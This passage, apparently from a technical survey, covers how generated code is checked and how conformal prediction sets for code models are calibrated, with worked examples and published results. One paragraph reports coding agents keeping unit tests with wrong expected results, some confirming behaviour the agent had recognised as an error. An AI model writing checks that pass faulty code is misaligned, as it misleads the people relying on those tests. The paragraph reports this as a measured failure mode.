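SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. Some had tests that were too strict or requirements that the description omitted. Others had weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass. One benchmark can therefore reject many correct solutions and also accept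 many incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Tests added to catch more incorrect programs can also reject correct ones. Yu and colleagues took steps to remove tests that were too specific to the developers' fix, but when they inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they still found such tests in 53. They corrected these before reporting their main result. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of the original 11,041. Their "false-negative rate" of 10.6% is the share of tasks with an over-specific test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

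An audit of only passing programs cannot find false rejections. To estimate a check's errors, people should therefore also read a random sample of the failing programs.

### Tests written by a model

If a task has no tests, a model can write some. It has to choose inputs that expose faults and give the right output for each input. Finding the right outputs is hard without a correct program to run.

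*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the validity of generated tests on 877 contest problems, counting a test as valid if eight known correct programs all passed it. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly from the problem description, only 42% of its tests were valid. An invalid test can reject every correct program, so a method that relies on generated tests has to filter out the invalid ones first.

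The researchers also ran the valid tests on 9,347 incorrect programs, chosen from real contest submissions because the programs failed in different ways. The best combination of model and method caught 63% of them. That method used a correct program to compute the outputs, and no method that lacked a correct program caught more than 36%.

These rates depend heavily on which incorrect programs the experiment uses. On a subset of 100 problems, one method caught nearly all the incorrect programs in the full set of submissions, but only slightly more than half of the selected ones. Most submissions contained common errors that almost any test would reveal. In a coverage study, the incorrect programs that matter are the ones written by the model being tested, so a false-pass rate measured on another collection may be of little use.

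*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) evaluated tests written by newer models on 619 larger tasks, with 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 89% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76% of the correct ones. A stricter measure requires the tests for a task to detect the original problem and judge every patch correctly. GPT-5.6-sol did best on this measure, but its tests met the requirement on only 9.2% of tasks.

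Which of the two models writes better tests depends on the purpose. In calibration, false passes are the more dangerous error, as with expanded admission, which favours the stricter tests. In a coverage measurement, false rejections matter too, and a check that rejects half of all correct patches could make a good method look poor.

The labels in this experiment come from the benchmarks' official tests, which can be wrong themselves. In one task, about the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of some network addresses, but the model's tests ignore it. The model's tests also require an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests do not. Lu and colleagues note that the issue specifies neither behaviour. The model's tests still count as too lenient on the first point and too strict on the second, only because they disagree with the official tests.

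Another danger is that a model that reads a program before writing tests for it may treat the program's current output as correct. The program will pass such tests even if that output is wrong. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three coding agents replace them. On average, the agents' tests caught more artificial bugs than the human ones. But when the researchers read the records of 675 runs by one agent, they found that in 75 of them (11.1%) the agent had kept tests with badly chosen expected results. Some of these tests confirmed behaviour that the agent had already recognised as an error.

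The researchers also looked for empty tests by replacing the body of each function with a stub that does nothing, rerunning the tests, and counting those that still passed. Anyone planning a coverage study can do the same with any set of tests before relying on it.

### Agreement among samples

Even without tests or a reference, one can compare a model's programs with one another. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two independently sampled programs return different outputs on a random input. It defines the model's error as the probability that one sampled program returns a wrong output on a random input.

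Suppose the task allows only one right output per input. If two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, and each of these equals the error. Therefore

incoherence ≤ 2 × error,

and the error is at least half the incoherence. For example, suppose a model writes a correct program 70% of the time, and otherwise always writes the same faulty program, which is wrong on every input. Two samples disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the error must be at least 21%. It is actually 30%.

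The inequality gives no upper limit on the error. If every sample tests for leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by 4, the samples agree on every input and the incoherence is zero, but they are all wrong about 1900. The same happens whenever a model misreads a task in the same way each time. By the calculation for passed tests, 598 random comparisons without a disagreement show with 95% confidence that the incoherence is at most 0.5%, but they don't show how often the programs are wrong.

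Shared mistakes are common. Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models and compared them on 1,000 fuzzed inputs. Among tasks where at least one output differed from the reference, the programs disagreed with one another on 69% in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and on 66% in HumanEval. On the remaining third or so, comparing the samples did not reveal the errors. For MBPP tasks without any disagreement, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. Sampling more programs helps somewhat. With GPT-4o on MBPP, going from 10 to 50 programs raised the detection rate from 72% to 81%.

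Incoherence describes a model's behaviour on a task but does not identify the correct program. A set whose programs disagree still succeeds if one of them is correct. To use agreement as a check, a study needs a further rule, such as accepting the programs in the largest group with identical outputs. If most samples share a mistake, this rule accepts those incorrect programs and rejects any correct ones. It is also unreliable when a task allows several correct outputs, because correct programs may then disagree.

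In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) also measure how much programs disagree. Two programs that differ on one of ten inputs count as closer than two that differ on all ten. One of their scores compares the first program a model writes with the alternatives. They evaluate it by the chance that a random failing program gets a higher uncertainty score than a random passing one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On LiveCodeBench, this chance was 81% to 84% across four models, compared with 53% to 69% for the incoherence-based score of Valentin and colleagues.

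BigCodeBench tasks often allow a range of outputs, so exact comparison put correct programs in different groups. He et al. therefore grouped programs by whether they satisfied conditions taken from the specification. The result was 67%, which is better than guessing but too low to use this method alone to decide which programs count as correct.

### A model as judge

A model can also judge whether a program is correct without running it. This check needs only the task description and the program, so it works even when the program is hard to execute, for example because it depends on an outside service. The judging model may accept code with a subtle fault or reject a correct but unusual solution. If it misreads the description in the same way as the model that wrote the program, it will approve the resulting mistake.

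The SWE-Bench Pro audit offers some indirect evidence, since both engineers and models judged the quality of the benchmark's tasks. The engineers marked 34.1% of the tasks as broken, and the model-based review, in which a researcher made the final decision, marked 27.4%. The gap was largest for tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the model-based review in 4.1%. If models overlook missing tests this often, they may also overlook missing behaviour in a program, although the audit did not measure that.

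A judge's error rates can change with the model, the instructions and the kind of task. A study that uses a judge should have people label a random sample of the judge's acceptances and refusals, and should publish both error rates.

### Proof against a formal specification

A formal specification defines mathematically which outputs are right for each allowed input. A proof that a program meets the specification covers every allowed input, including those that tests would miss. Software called a proof checker can verify each step, so it does not matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Such specifications and proofs can be written in languages such as Lean and Dafny.

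A check that requires a proof of correctness rejects a correct program if nobody finds a proof. Some false rejections are unavoidable, because a method that found a proof for every correct program would contradict the argument that no machine can list every correct solution without including wrong ones. Benchmarks also rarely include formal specifications, so someone has to write one from each task's ordinary-language description.

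Errors in this translation lead to false passes. Suppose the specification for removing duplicates requires that no value appear twice in the output and that every output value come from the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets both requirements, and this is easy to prove. The specification also has to require that every input value appear in the output. Even with that requirement, the specification accepts the sorting version, which is wrong for a user who wants to keep the original order.

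A proof can also rest on a false assumption about the computer. In the 1980s Jon Bentley published a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, with a proof that it was correct. The program finds the middle of a range by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the version in Java's standard library, which used the same method, failed on lists of about a billion items. The sum became too large for the computer's whole-number format, which has a limit that the proof did not account for.

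Testing the specification on outputs already known to be right or wrong can reveal such errors. For the input list [3, 1], a specification of duplicate removal should accept [3, 1] and reject the empty list. The faulty specification above accepts both, so this one example exposes the missing requirement.

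## Sampling programs until the set holds one that passes

The methods below build prediction sets by drawing programs from the model, since nobody can score every possible program. They use calibration tasks to decide how many programs to draw or which ones to keep. Each method has a sampling budget, the largest number of programs it may draw for one task. If a study checks programs with tests, their guarantees apply to test-pass coverage.

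### A calibrated stopping rule

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach and colleagues build the set one output at a time. The user chooses a score for the quality of a single output, a score for the similarity of two outputs, and a score for confidence in the whole set. Each score has a threshold, and the method repeats these steps for a task:

1. Draw an output from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality is below the quality threshold.
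3. Discard it if it is too similar to an output already in the set.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if confidence in the set has reached its threshold.

If confidence never gets that high, sampling ends at a fixed budget, which was 20 draws in their experiments. They measured an output's quality by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length, and similarity by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. To measure confidence in the set, they tried the number of draws so far, the best quality in the set, and the sum of the qualities.

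Suppose the task is to remove duplicates from a list. The quality threshold is 0.3, the similarity limit is 0.9, and sampling stops when the qualities add up to 1. The first program is faulty because it compares each element only with its neighbour, but its quality is 0.5, so it goes into the set. The second has a quality of only 0.2, so the method discards it. The third is the first with a variable renamed, and the method discards it too because the similarity between them is 0.95. The fourth is the dictionary version, with a quality of 0.6. Adding it brings the sum to 1.1, so sampling stops after four draws. The set then holds two programs, one of them correct.

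This example required no tests because the method needs them only for calibration, when Learn Then Test determines which combinations of the three thresholds are safe. For each combination, we count the calibration tasks whose final set contains no acceptable output, and the binomial sum from the PAC rule converts this count into a p-value. Quach and colleagues use part of the calibration data to select and order the most promising combinations, then apply fixed sequence testing to them on the rest. Among the combinations that pass, they choose the one with the best balance of small sets and few wasted draws. If none passes, the method returns no usable sets.

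Quach and colleagues assume that the check, which they call the admission function A, "is a good proxy for assessing generation quality." They prove that, as with expanded admission, the guarantee still holds if the check rejects some correct programs, provided it never passes an incorrect one. Tests can pass incorrect programs, however, and sampling may then stop before the set holds a correct one. They consider asking real users whether an output is acceptable the most reliable check, but this is often expensive.

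They did not test the method on code, where the third step is a problem because programs with similar wording can behave differently. In the reference solution for the duplicates task, changing `if x not in out` to `if x in out` barely alters the text but makes the function always return an empty list. If the faulty version is sampled first, the method may discard the correct one as a near-duplicate. Calibration counts these losses as misses, so the guarantee still holds, but the method may have to draw more programs or give up on a target that the model could have met.

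### Predicting the number of draws

Quach and colleagues also mention a much simpler rule, as a toy example. Suppose each draw passes with a known probability f, independently of the others. Then n draws all fail with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and the smallest n that keeps this probability at or below α is

⌈ln α / ln(1 − f)⌉.

With f = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the ratio is 2.303/0.357 = 6.46, which rounds up to 7. Six draws would all fail 11.8% of the time, and seven would all fail 8.2% of the time.

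The rule goes wrong if f is only an average over tasks. Suppose a model passes with probability 0.6 on half of the tasks and never passes on the other half. The average is still 0.3, but seven draws produce a passing program on only about 50% of the tasks. Shahrokhi and colleagues therefore estimate f separately for each task and then use conformal prediction to correct the resulting number. They call their method Generative Prediction Sets, or GPS. With a sampling budget of 25, it works as follows:

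1. For each calibration task, draw programs and record K, the number of draws needed to get the first one that passes. If all 25 fail, record K = 26.
2. On a separate group of tasks, train a predictor that estimates the pass probability f(x) from the task description x.
3. Put f(x) into the formula above to get a first estimate q(x) of the number of draws.
4. Give each calibration task the score max(0, K − q(x)), the number of draws by which the estimate fell short.
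5. Sort the scores, take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the correction, and add it to q(x) for every new task.
6. If the total is at most 25, draw that many programs and return the distinct ones. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose there are 19 calibration tasks and α = 0.1, so the correction is the 18th smallest score. The estimate was enough on 15 tasks and fell short by 1, 2, 4 and 19 draws on the others, so the correction is 4. (The shortfall of 19 comes from a task where the estimate was 7 and none of the 25 programs passed.) A new task with f(x) = 0.3 gets 7 + 4 = 11 draws, and an easier one with f(x) = 0.8 gets 2 + 4 = 6. With f(x) = 0.1, the total is 22 + 4 = 26, and GPS abstains.

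The ranking argument from split conformal prediction applies to these scores, so the corrected number is at least K with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the predictor is poor, although a poor predictor leads to more draws and more abstention.

GPS fixes the number of draws before the model writes any programs, so the model can write them all in one batch. Conformal Language Modeling checks each output to determine whether to draw another. This is slower, but the method can stop early when the first few outputs look good.

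### The error floor

If none of the programs within the budget passes, no stopping rule can return a set that contains a passing program. Suppose this happens on 15% of tasks. Returning all 25 programs every time then gives a test-pass coverage of 85%, so a method can reach 90% only if it abstains on some tasks and those abstentions count as successes.

How often the method must abstain depends on how well it recognises the hopeless tasks. If it recognised them perfectly, it could reach the 90% target by abstaining on a third of them, or 5% of all tasks, and would still return a passing program on 85% of all tasks. If it abstained at random, only 15% of its abstentions would replace a miss, so it would have to abstain on 33% of all tasks to reach 90%, and users would get a passing program on only 57%.

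Conformal Language Modeling abstains on either every task or none, depending on whether it finds a valid setting for the calibration set. Shahrokhi and colleagues observed a floor of about 15% when GPT-4o mini had 25 attempts at each problem in the MATH benchmark. Conformal Language Modeling abstained on every problem at targets of 85% and 90%, while the better version of GPS abstained on 29% of problems at the 90% target.

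GPS also becomes all-or-nothing if its predictor gives every task the same f(x). The tasks without a passing program then have the highest scores. If too many tasks lack a passing program, the correction pushes every total above 25.

Quach and colleagues point out that the useful targets lie between the success rate of one draw and the success rate of the full budget. For code with a budget of 25 programs, these rates are pass@1 and pass@25. If a model's first program passes on 81% of tasks, one draw already meets an 80% target without calibration.

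### Abstention counts as coverage

The coverage proof for GPS relies on treating abstention as returning the set of all programs. It starts from the fact that the corrected number of draws is at least K with probability at least 1 − α. When this holds and the corrected number is within the budget, one of the drawn programs passes. If the corrected number exceeds the budget, the prediction set is the whole output space, which contains a passing program as long as one exists.

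The mathematics is sound, but any report of GPS's coverage should also give the share of tasks on which the method returns a finite set containing a passing program. This *usable coverage* equals coverage minus the abstention rate.

Shahrokhi and colleagues define "non-abstention coverage" in the same way, but their tables for GPS don't match the definition. In one case GPS abstains on every task and still has a non-abstention coverage of 28%, which is impossible. The usable coverage in the next table is therefore their coverage figure minus their abstention figure.

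### Results on programming tasks

Shahrokhi and colleagues tested both methods on MBPP and on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science tasks. They used GPT-4o mini on both benchmarks, Llama 3 8B and Phi-2 on MBPP, and Gemma 2 27B on DS-1000. They allowed up to 25 programs per task and averaged the results over 100 trials. These models are several generations old, so the results are more informative about the methods than about what current models can do.

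One version of GPS, GPS-L, predicts the pass probability with a linear regression on the likelihood the model assigns to the task description. The other, GPS-HS, uses a small neural network that takes a model's internal activations as input. GPT-4o mini's activations are not public, so the researchers gave the description to Phi-2 and used its activations instead.

Conformal Language Modeling has a PAC guarantee, here with 95% confidence, while GPS has a marginal one. To make the two guarantees comparable, Shahrokhi and colleagues ran GPS at a stricter level than the nominal α. For α = 0.1, they used 0.059 on DS-1000, which had 200 calibration tasks, and 0.053 on MBPP, which had 113.

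The table gives results for GPS-HS. The last two columns are averages over the tasks without abstention.

| Benchmark and model | Nominal α | Coverage | Abstention | Usable coverage | Programs drawn | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, GPT-4o mini | 0.1 | 96% | 84% | 12% | 24.8 | 4.9 |
| DS-1000, GPT-4o mini | 0.3 | 78% | 44% | 34% | 21.1 | 4.2 |
| DS-1000, GPT-4o mini | 0.5 | 59% | 17% | 42% | 15.9 | 3.4 |
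| DS-1000, Gemma 2 27B | 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 9% | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| DS-1000, Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 59% | 34% | 25% | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| MBPP, Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 90% | 46% | 44% | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| MBPP, Llama 3 8B | 0.4 | 71% | 0% | 71% | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| MBPP, GPT-4o mini | 0.2 | 100% | 99% | 1% | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| MBPP, GPT-4o mini | 0.3 | 83% | 5% | 78% | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The headings of the last two columns appear to be swapped in the original tables, since the "set size" is often larger than the "number of samples", and a set cannot contain more distinct programs than the model wrote. The table above therefore switches the two headings.

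The first row has a coverage of 96%, but most of that comes from abstentions. GPS returned a set on only 16% of the tasks, and about three quarters of those sets contained a passing program. That share is below 90%, but the 90% target applies to sets and abstentions together. The stricter level explains only part of the abstention. At a nominal α of 0.15, GPS ran at 0.099, which is close to the level for an ordinary marginal guarantee of 90%. It still abstained on 77% of the tasks, and its usable coverage was 16%.

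Conformal Language Modeling found no valid setting on DS-1000 at any α from 0.1 to 0.5, with either model or in any of its four versions. The tables report this as 100% coverage with 100% abstention. Even the 50% target allows at most 87 misses with 200 calibration tasks and 95% confidence. A model would have to solve at least 113 of the 200 tasks within 25 draws, and the result suggests that neither model did. GPS-L was hardly better. With GPT-4o mini, it abstained on at least 96% of the tasks at every target, so the advantage of GPS-HS on this benchmark came from its better predictor.

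The low number of distinct programs may also have hurt the results. In the first row, almost 25 draws produced only about five different programs. The researchers used a temperature of 0.2, which makes the model choose its most probable continuations most of the time. A higher temperature would produce more variety and might lower the error floor, but it might also make each program less likely to pass.

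GPT-4o mini's first program already passed on about 81% of MBPP tasks. The prompt included one of each task's tests, so these passes are somewhat weaker evidence of correctness than passes on unseen tests. GPS drew only one program per task at α = 0.35 and above, and it abstained on almost every task at α = 0.2, so calibration made a real difference only between those values. GPS-HS had a usable coverage of 59% at α = 0.25 and 78% at α = 0.3, compared with 42% and 65% for the best version of Conformal Language Modeling. At α = 0.2, Conformal Language Modeling was ahead, 5% to 1%, but both figures are too low to be of practical use.

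Averages over trials can be misleading when a method abstains on either every problem or none in a given trial. At α = 0.25, one version of Conformal Language Modeling averaged 90% coverage and 53% abstention on MBPP with GPT-4o mini. It therefore returned no usable sets in 53 of the 100 trials, which counts as 100% coverage. Its average coverage in the other 47 trials was about 79%.

The rejection steps can also remove good programs. At α = 0.5, with the same model and benchmark, the versions with rejection drew one program per task and rejected it on 28% of the tasks, leaving those sets empty. Coverage was 63%, whereas keeping every program would have given 81%. Calibration favoured this setting because it makes the sets smaller and still meets the 50% target.

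### Other ways to handle answers the model never wrote

Several newer methods also deal with tasks on which sampling fails, but their published experiments use short-answer questions or other ordinary-language tasks, not code. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add an element called "Everything Else" to the possible answers, which stands for every answer the model did not produce. A set with this element always counts as covered, so including it has the same effect as abstaining. Noorani and colleagues report both the coverage and how often the element appears.

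To decide when to include it, they estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw gives a new answer. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of draws. Suppose we run ten programs on a few fixed inputs, group them by their outputs, and get groups of 5, 2, 2 and 1. One group has a single member, so the estimate is 1/10. If we compared the programs' text instead and all ten differed, the estimate would be 10/10. To use this method on code, a study would therefore have to group programs by behaviour.

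A related formula estimates how much one more draw would reduce the missing mass. The estimate is twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of draws, which in the example is 2 × 2/100 = 0.04. The method stops sampling when the expected reduction becomes small, so it uses more of the sampling budget on tasks where new answers keep appearing.

On GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, this approach had to include the "Everything Else" element in 16% of its sets to reach a 95% coverage target. Noorani and colleagues added the same element to Conformal Language Modeling, which needed it in 70% of sets with the same average number of draws. The other two experiments were on naming geometric shapes and reasoning about dates.

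The missing mass measures how likely the next sample is to give a new answer, whether right or wrong. Like agreement among samples, it cannot reveal a mistake that all the sampled programs share. Calibration preserves the coverage guarantee, but if such mistakes are common, the method has to add "Everything Else" to many more sets.

To compare the remaining methods, suppose we sample 25 programs for each of 200 calibration tasks, and on 30 of those tasks none of the programs passes.

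In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) choose one number of draws for all questions. For each candidate number, they count the calibration questions without an acceptable answer and compute a Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest true failure rate compatible with that count at the chosen confidence. They use the smallest number of draws whose limit is within the permitted risk α. In the example, the limit for 25 draws is about 19.8% at 95% confidence, so SAFER would proceed if α were 20% but abstain altogether if it were 15%.

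A second stage filters out doubtful answers. If the draws include an acceptable answer, the filter removes it with probability at most β, so the total risk is at most α + β − αβ, or 14.5% for α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues used these settings on the TriviaQA question set and measured miss rates between 12.5% and 13.8% for five models.

*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates sampling failures, where the model never produces an acceptable answer, from selection failures, where the filter removes it. This distinction would also be useful for code, because drawing more programs can reduce only sampling failures. In the example, *MiRD*'s estimate of the sampling-failure rate is (30 + 1)/201, or 15.4%. This is lower than SAFER's 19.8% because it bounds the rate only on average over calibration sets. If the selection stage adds at most 5%, the total failure rate is at most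 20.4%.

To set the filter, Hu and colleagues score the known right answer to every calibration question, including those where sampling failed. Their guarantee assumes that these scores are exchangeable with the score of the best acceptable answer the model writes for a new question. For code, the known answer would be the benchmark author's reference solution, and a model may well give it a worse score than its own passing programs. Anyone applying MiRD to code would therefore have to examine this assumption closely.

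Their experiments on three question-answering datasets also show that the error floor depends on how answers are checked. With 20 draws per question on TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B failed to produce an acceptable answer for 0.4% of the questions under a loose similarity rule, 7.6% under a strict one, and 10.7% when the answer and the reference had to imply each other. The floor for generated code likewise depends on the tests as well as on the model and the sampling budget.

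In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the floor first and guarantee coverage only for risks above it. In the example, their minimum risk is 30/201, or 14.9%, but their threshold formula requires 31/201, or 15.4%. They tested the method on six language-generation datasets, including medical and financial questions.

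A risk target can look achievable by chance when it is not. Suppose the true sampling-failure rate is 16% and the user asks for a risk of 15%. Nearly a third of calibration sets with 200 tasks would contain few enough failures to make the target look achievable, and the method would then return sets that miss at least 16% of the time. SAFER's confidence limit keeps the probability of this mistake below a level the user chooses. The method of Li and colleagues has no such limit, and its guarantee holds on average only if calibration sets that lead it to decline to return a prediction set count as covered.

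## Representing a set as a program with holes

A list of sampled programs contains no correct program if the model fails to write one within its sampling budget. An alternative is to take one program from the model and replace its doubtful parts with holes. The prediction set is then every program that can be made by filling the holes in this partial program. The set is usually infinite, but the partial program fits on a few lines. The set can include programs that the model would never have written. This method also has no error floor, because a hole can grow until it replaces the whole program.

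### Membership by comparing syntax trees

Before a computer runs a program, it turns the text into a syntax tree. Each node is a unit of code, such as a loop, a condition or a name, and its children are the smaller units inside it. Suppose a model writes this attempt at the duplicates task:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in xs:
            out.append(x)
    return out
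```

The condition should compare `x` with `out`. It uses `xs` instead, which always contains `x`, so the function always returns an empty list. In simplified form, the syntax tree has 17 nodes:

```
function dedupe
├── argument xs
├── assignment
│   ├── out
│   └── empty list
├── for
│   ├── x
│   ├── xs
│   └── if
│       ├── not in
│       │   ├── x
│       │   └── xs      <- becomes the hole
│       └── append
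│           ├── out
│           └── x
└── return
    └── out
```

Removing the marked node turns the condition into `if x not in ??:`, where ?? is the hole, and leaves 16 nodes. A program belongs to the set if its tree contains all the remaining nodes with the same connections. The reference solution belongs to the set, with `out` filling the hole. Renaming `out` to `result` in the reference excludes it, because three of the remaining nodes are called `out`. The dictionary version is also excluded, because it has no loop. The set leaves out these two correct programs and includes many incorrect ones, such as the original attempt.

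*PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) introduced partial programs as prediction sets with a coverage guarantee. The method removes only complete subtrees, so that the result stays readable. For example, it could turn `print([1,2,3])` into `print([??])`, but not into `print([??)`, which has an unmatched bracket.

A hole can take any text that makes the whole program valid. The definition in *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (2017) is stricter, because each hole belongs to a category of the language's grammar and accepts only code of that category. One example in Khakhar and colleagues, a database query in SQL, contains `JOIN ?? on ??`. The reference query joins two more tables at this point, so one of the holes must contain an entire second join.

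Khakhar and colleagues describe the membership test as checking that the other tree contains every remaining node. Taken literally, this test also accepts the reference with an extra line `out.sort()` before the return, even though filling the hole cannot produce that program. A strict test also has to compare the number and order of each node's children outside the hole.

### Where the holes go

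The method of Khakhar and colleagues has five steps:

1. Let the model write its most likely program, and build the syntax tree.
2. Give each leaf (a node without children) an uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.
3. For each threshold τ in a fixed series, remove as few nodes as possible so that the uncertainties of the remaining leaves add up to at most τ.
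4. For each threshold, count the calibration tasks whose partial program does not include the reference solution.
5. Use the largest threshold with no more than the allowed number of misses.

A removed leaf no longer adds to the total, because the hole allows every alternative to it. Suppose that in the example the wrong `xs` has an uncertainty of 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.2. The `x` beside it has 0.1, the append line has 0.2, and everything else has 0.2 together. With at most one hole, the results are:

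| Threshold τ | The hole replaces | Uncertainty left | Nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Nothing | 2.1 | 0 of 17 |
| 1.0 | `xs` in the condition | 0.5 | 1 of 17 |
| 0.4 | The whole condition | 0.4 | 3 of 17 |
| 0.3 | The whole `if` statement | 0.2 | 7 of 17 |
| 0 | The whole function | 0 | 17 of 17 |

For longer programs with several holes, step 3 is an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns and linear constraints. Each node has an unknown that is 1 if the method removes the node and 0 if not. The constraints are that removing a node also removes its children, that the number of removed subtrees stays within a limit, and that the remaining uncertainty is at most τ.

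A node removed at one threshold τ must also be removed at every lower threshold. Lowering τ can then only add programs to the set, so the sets are nested, as the PAC rule for choosing a threshold requires.

Requiring the sets to be nested can remove more code than necessary. Suppose a program has a total uncertainty of 3.0, including 1.0 in a one-node part A and 1.5 in a separate five-node part B. The smallest subtree that contains both has 12 nodes. If only one hole is allowed, removing A is enough for τ = 2.0, and removing B is enough for τ = 1.5. But a hole at B does not contain A, so these sets are not nested. The method must either remove B at both thresholds or remove A at τ = 2.0 and the 12-node subtree at τ = 1.5. It minimises the total number of nodes removed across all thresholds, so it chooses B at both and removes five nodes at τ = 2.0, where removing one would have been enough.

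### The allowed number of misses

The allowed number of misses, k(ε, δ, n), is the largest k for which the binomial sum in the PAC rule of Park and colleagues is below δ. If half of HumanEval is used for calibration, n = 82. With ε = δ = 0.1, the sum is 0.078 for k = 4 and 0.159 for k = 5, so four misses are allowed. The sets must therefore cover at least 78 of the 82 calibration tasks, or 95%, to support a guarantee of 90% coverage. With δ = 0.01, the value Khakhar and colleagues used, only two misses are allowed.

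The gap shrinks with more data. With 7,000 calibration tasks, ε = 0.15, and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 980 misses, or 14%.

### Results for SQL and Python

Khakhar and colleagues tested the method on SQL and Python. For SQL, the PICARD model translated questions from the Spider dataset into database queries. For Python, OpenAI's Codex received a problem from APPS or HumanEval with the first lines of a solution and wrote the rest. The Python examples in their paper are single lines, which are much easier to match than whole functions.

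At ε = 0.15, the method removed about 45% of the nodes for SQL and about 55% for Python. A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the least likely node, removed about 55% for SQL and 65% for Python. Both methods reached the 85% target. The limit on the number of holes made little difference, and a single hole was usually enough.

These removals are large for a modest gain in coverage. The model's single best program already matched the target about 70% of the time for PICARD and 74% for Codex on APPS. Raising coverage from 74% to at least 85% required removing more than half of the Python code, because the method cannot identify the programs that are already right and so removes parts of those too.

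One reason is that token probabilities, which a model assigns to the short pieces of text it writes one at a time, are a poor guide to errors. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had stronger models repair faulty programs with as few changes as possible, then checked whether the original model's probabilities pointed to the changed lines. GPT-4o gave an unchanged line higher confidence than a changed one only 61% of the time, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did so 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A small classifier trained on a model's internal activations reached 76% to 83%, but for GPT-4o's code it reached only 55% to 67% on benchmarks left out of its training. A poor guide to errors makes the holes larger, though it does not invalidate the coverage guarantee.

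### The guarantee covers the reference solution

In this method, a set counts as a success only if it contains the reference solution, not just any correct program. In one SQL example, the reference query groups concerts by `t1.stadium_id`, while the model's query groups them by `t2.stadium_id`. Both queries join the two tables where these columns are equal, so the groups are the same. The method still needs a hole there for the set to contain the reference.

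A faulty program may also be much closer to some other correct program than to the reference. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, the stronger models that Gros and Devanbu used repaired 54 of GPT-4o's failing programs by changing 18% of the tokens on average. For another 26, the models found no repair, and comparison with the reference marked 71% of the tokens as wrong. Those 26 were for different and possibly harder tasks, so the difference between the two figures may not come from the reference alone. But a method that must reach the reference probably has to remove code that a smaller correction would keep.

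### Adding programs that pass the tests

Xu and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 with RisCoSet, the method that adds passing programs to the list of correct ones. It calibrates on whether the partial program contains any program from the list. It also drops the nesting constraint and finds the smallest removal for each threshold separately. In the example with parts A and B, it would remove one node at the first threshold and five at the second.

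Without nesting, the PAC rule no longer applies, so RisCoSet sets the threshold with Learn Then Test. It uses fixed sequence testing, starting with the lowest threshold, where the hole replaces the whole program and nothing can be missed. The p-value for each threshold is

p = e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ number of misses),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of misses among n tasks if the true rate is α, and e is about 2.718.

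The factor e comes from a general inequality for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1. Here every loss is either 0 or 1, so the binomial probability is a valid p-value without it. With 82 tasks and α = δ = 0.1, the factor reduces the number of allowed misses from four to three. If the search begins from two starting points instead of one, each is assigned half of δ, and the limit falls to two.

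Xu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Llama 3.1 70B on HumanEval, 1,000 introductory problems from APPS, and a cleaned version of MBPP with nearly 500 problems. They split each dataset randomly in half for calibration and testing, and averaged the results over 100 splits. They normally allowed one hole, drew 20 extra programs per calibration task and set δ to 0.1.

Average coverage was above the target in all cases. At α = 0.15, RisCoSet reduced node removal by 24.5% on MBPP and 20.3% on APPS compared with the better of two earlier methods. Part of this reduction may come from an easier requirement, because the method of Khakhar and colleagues has to include one particular program, while RisCoSet has to include at least one program from a list. The comparison also changes both the list and the nesting rule, so it does not show how much each contributed.

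The holes are still very large at stricter targets. At α = 0.1 on MBPP, RisCoSet removed 82.3% of the nodes on average and covered 92.1% of the tasks. In a tree of 17 nodes, that would leave three. The examples Xu and colleagues print look much better, with only one to seven nodes removed.

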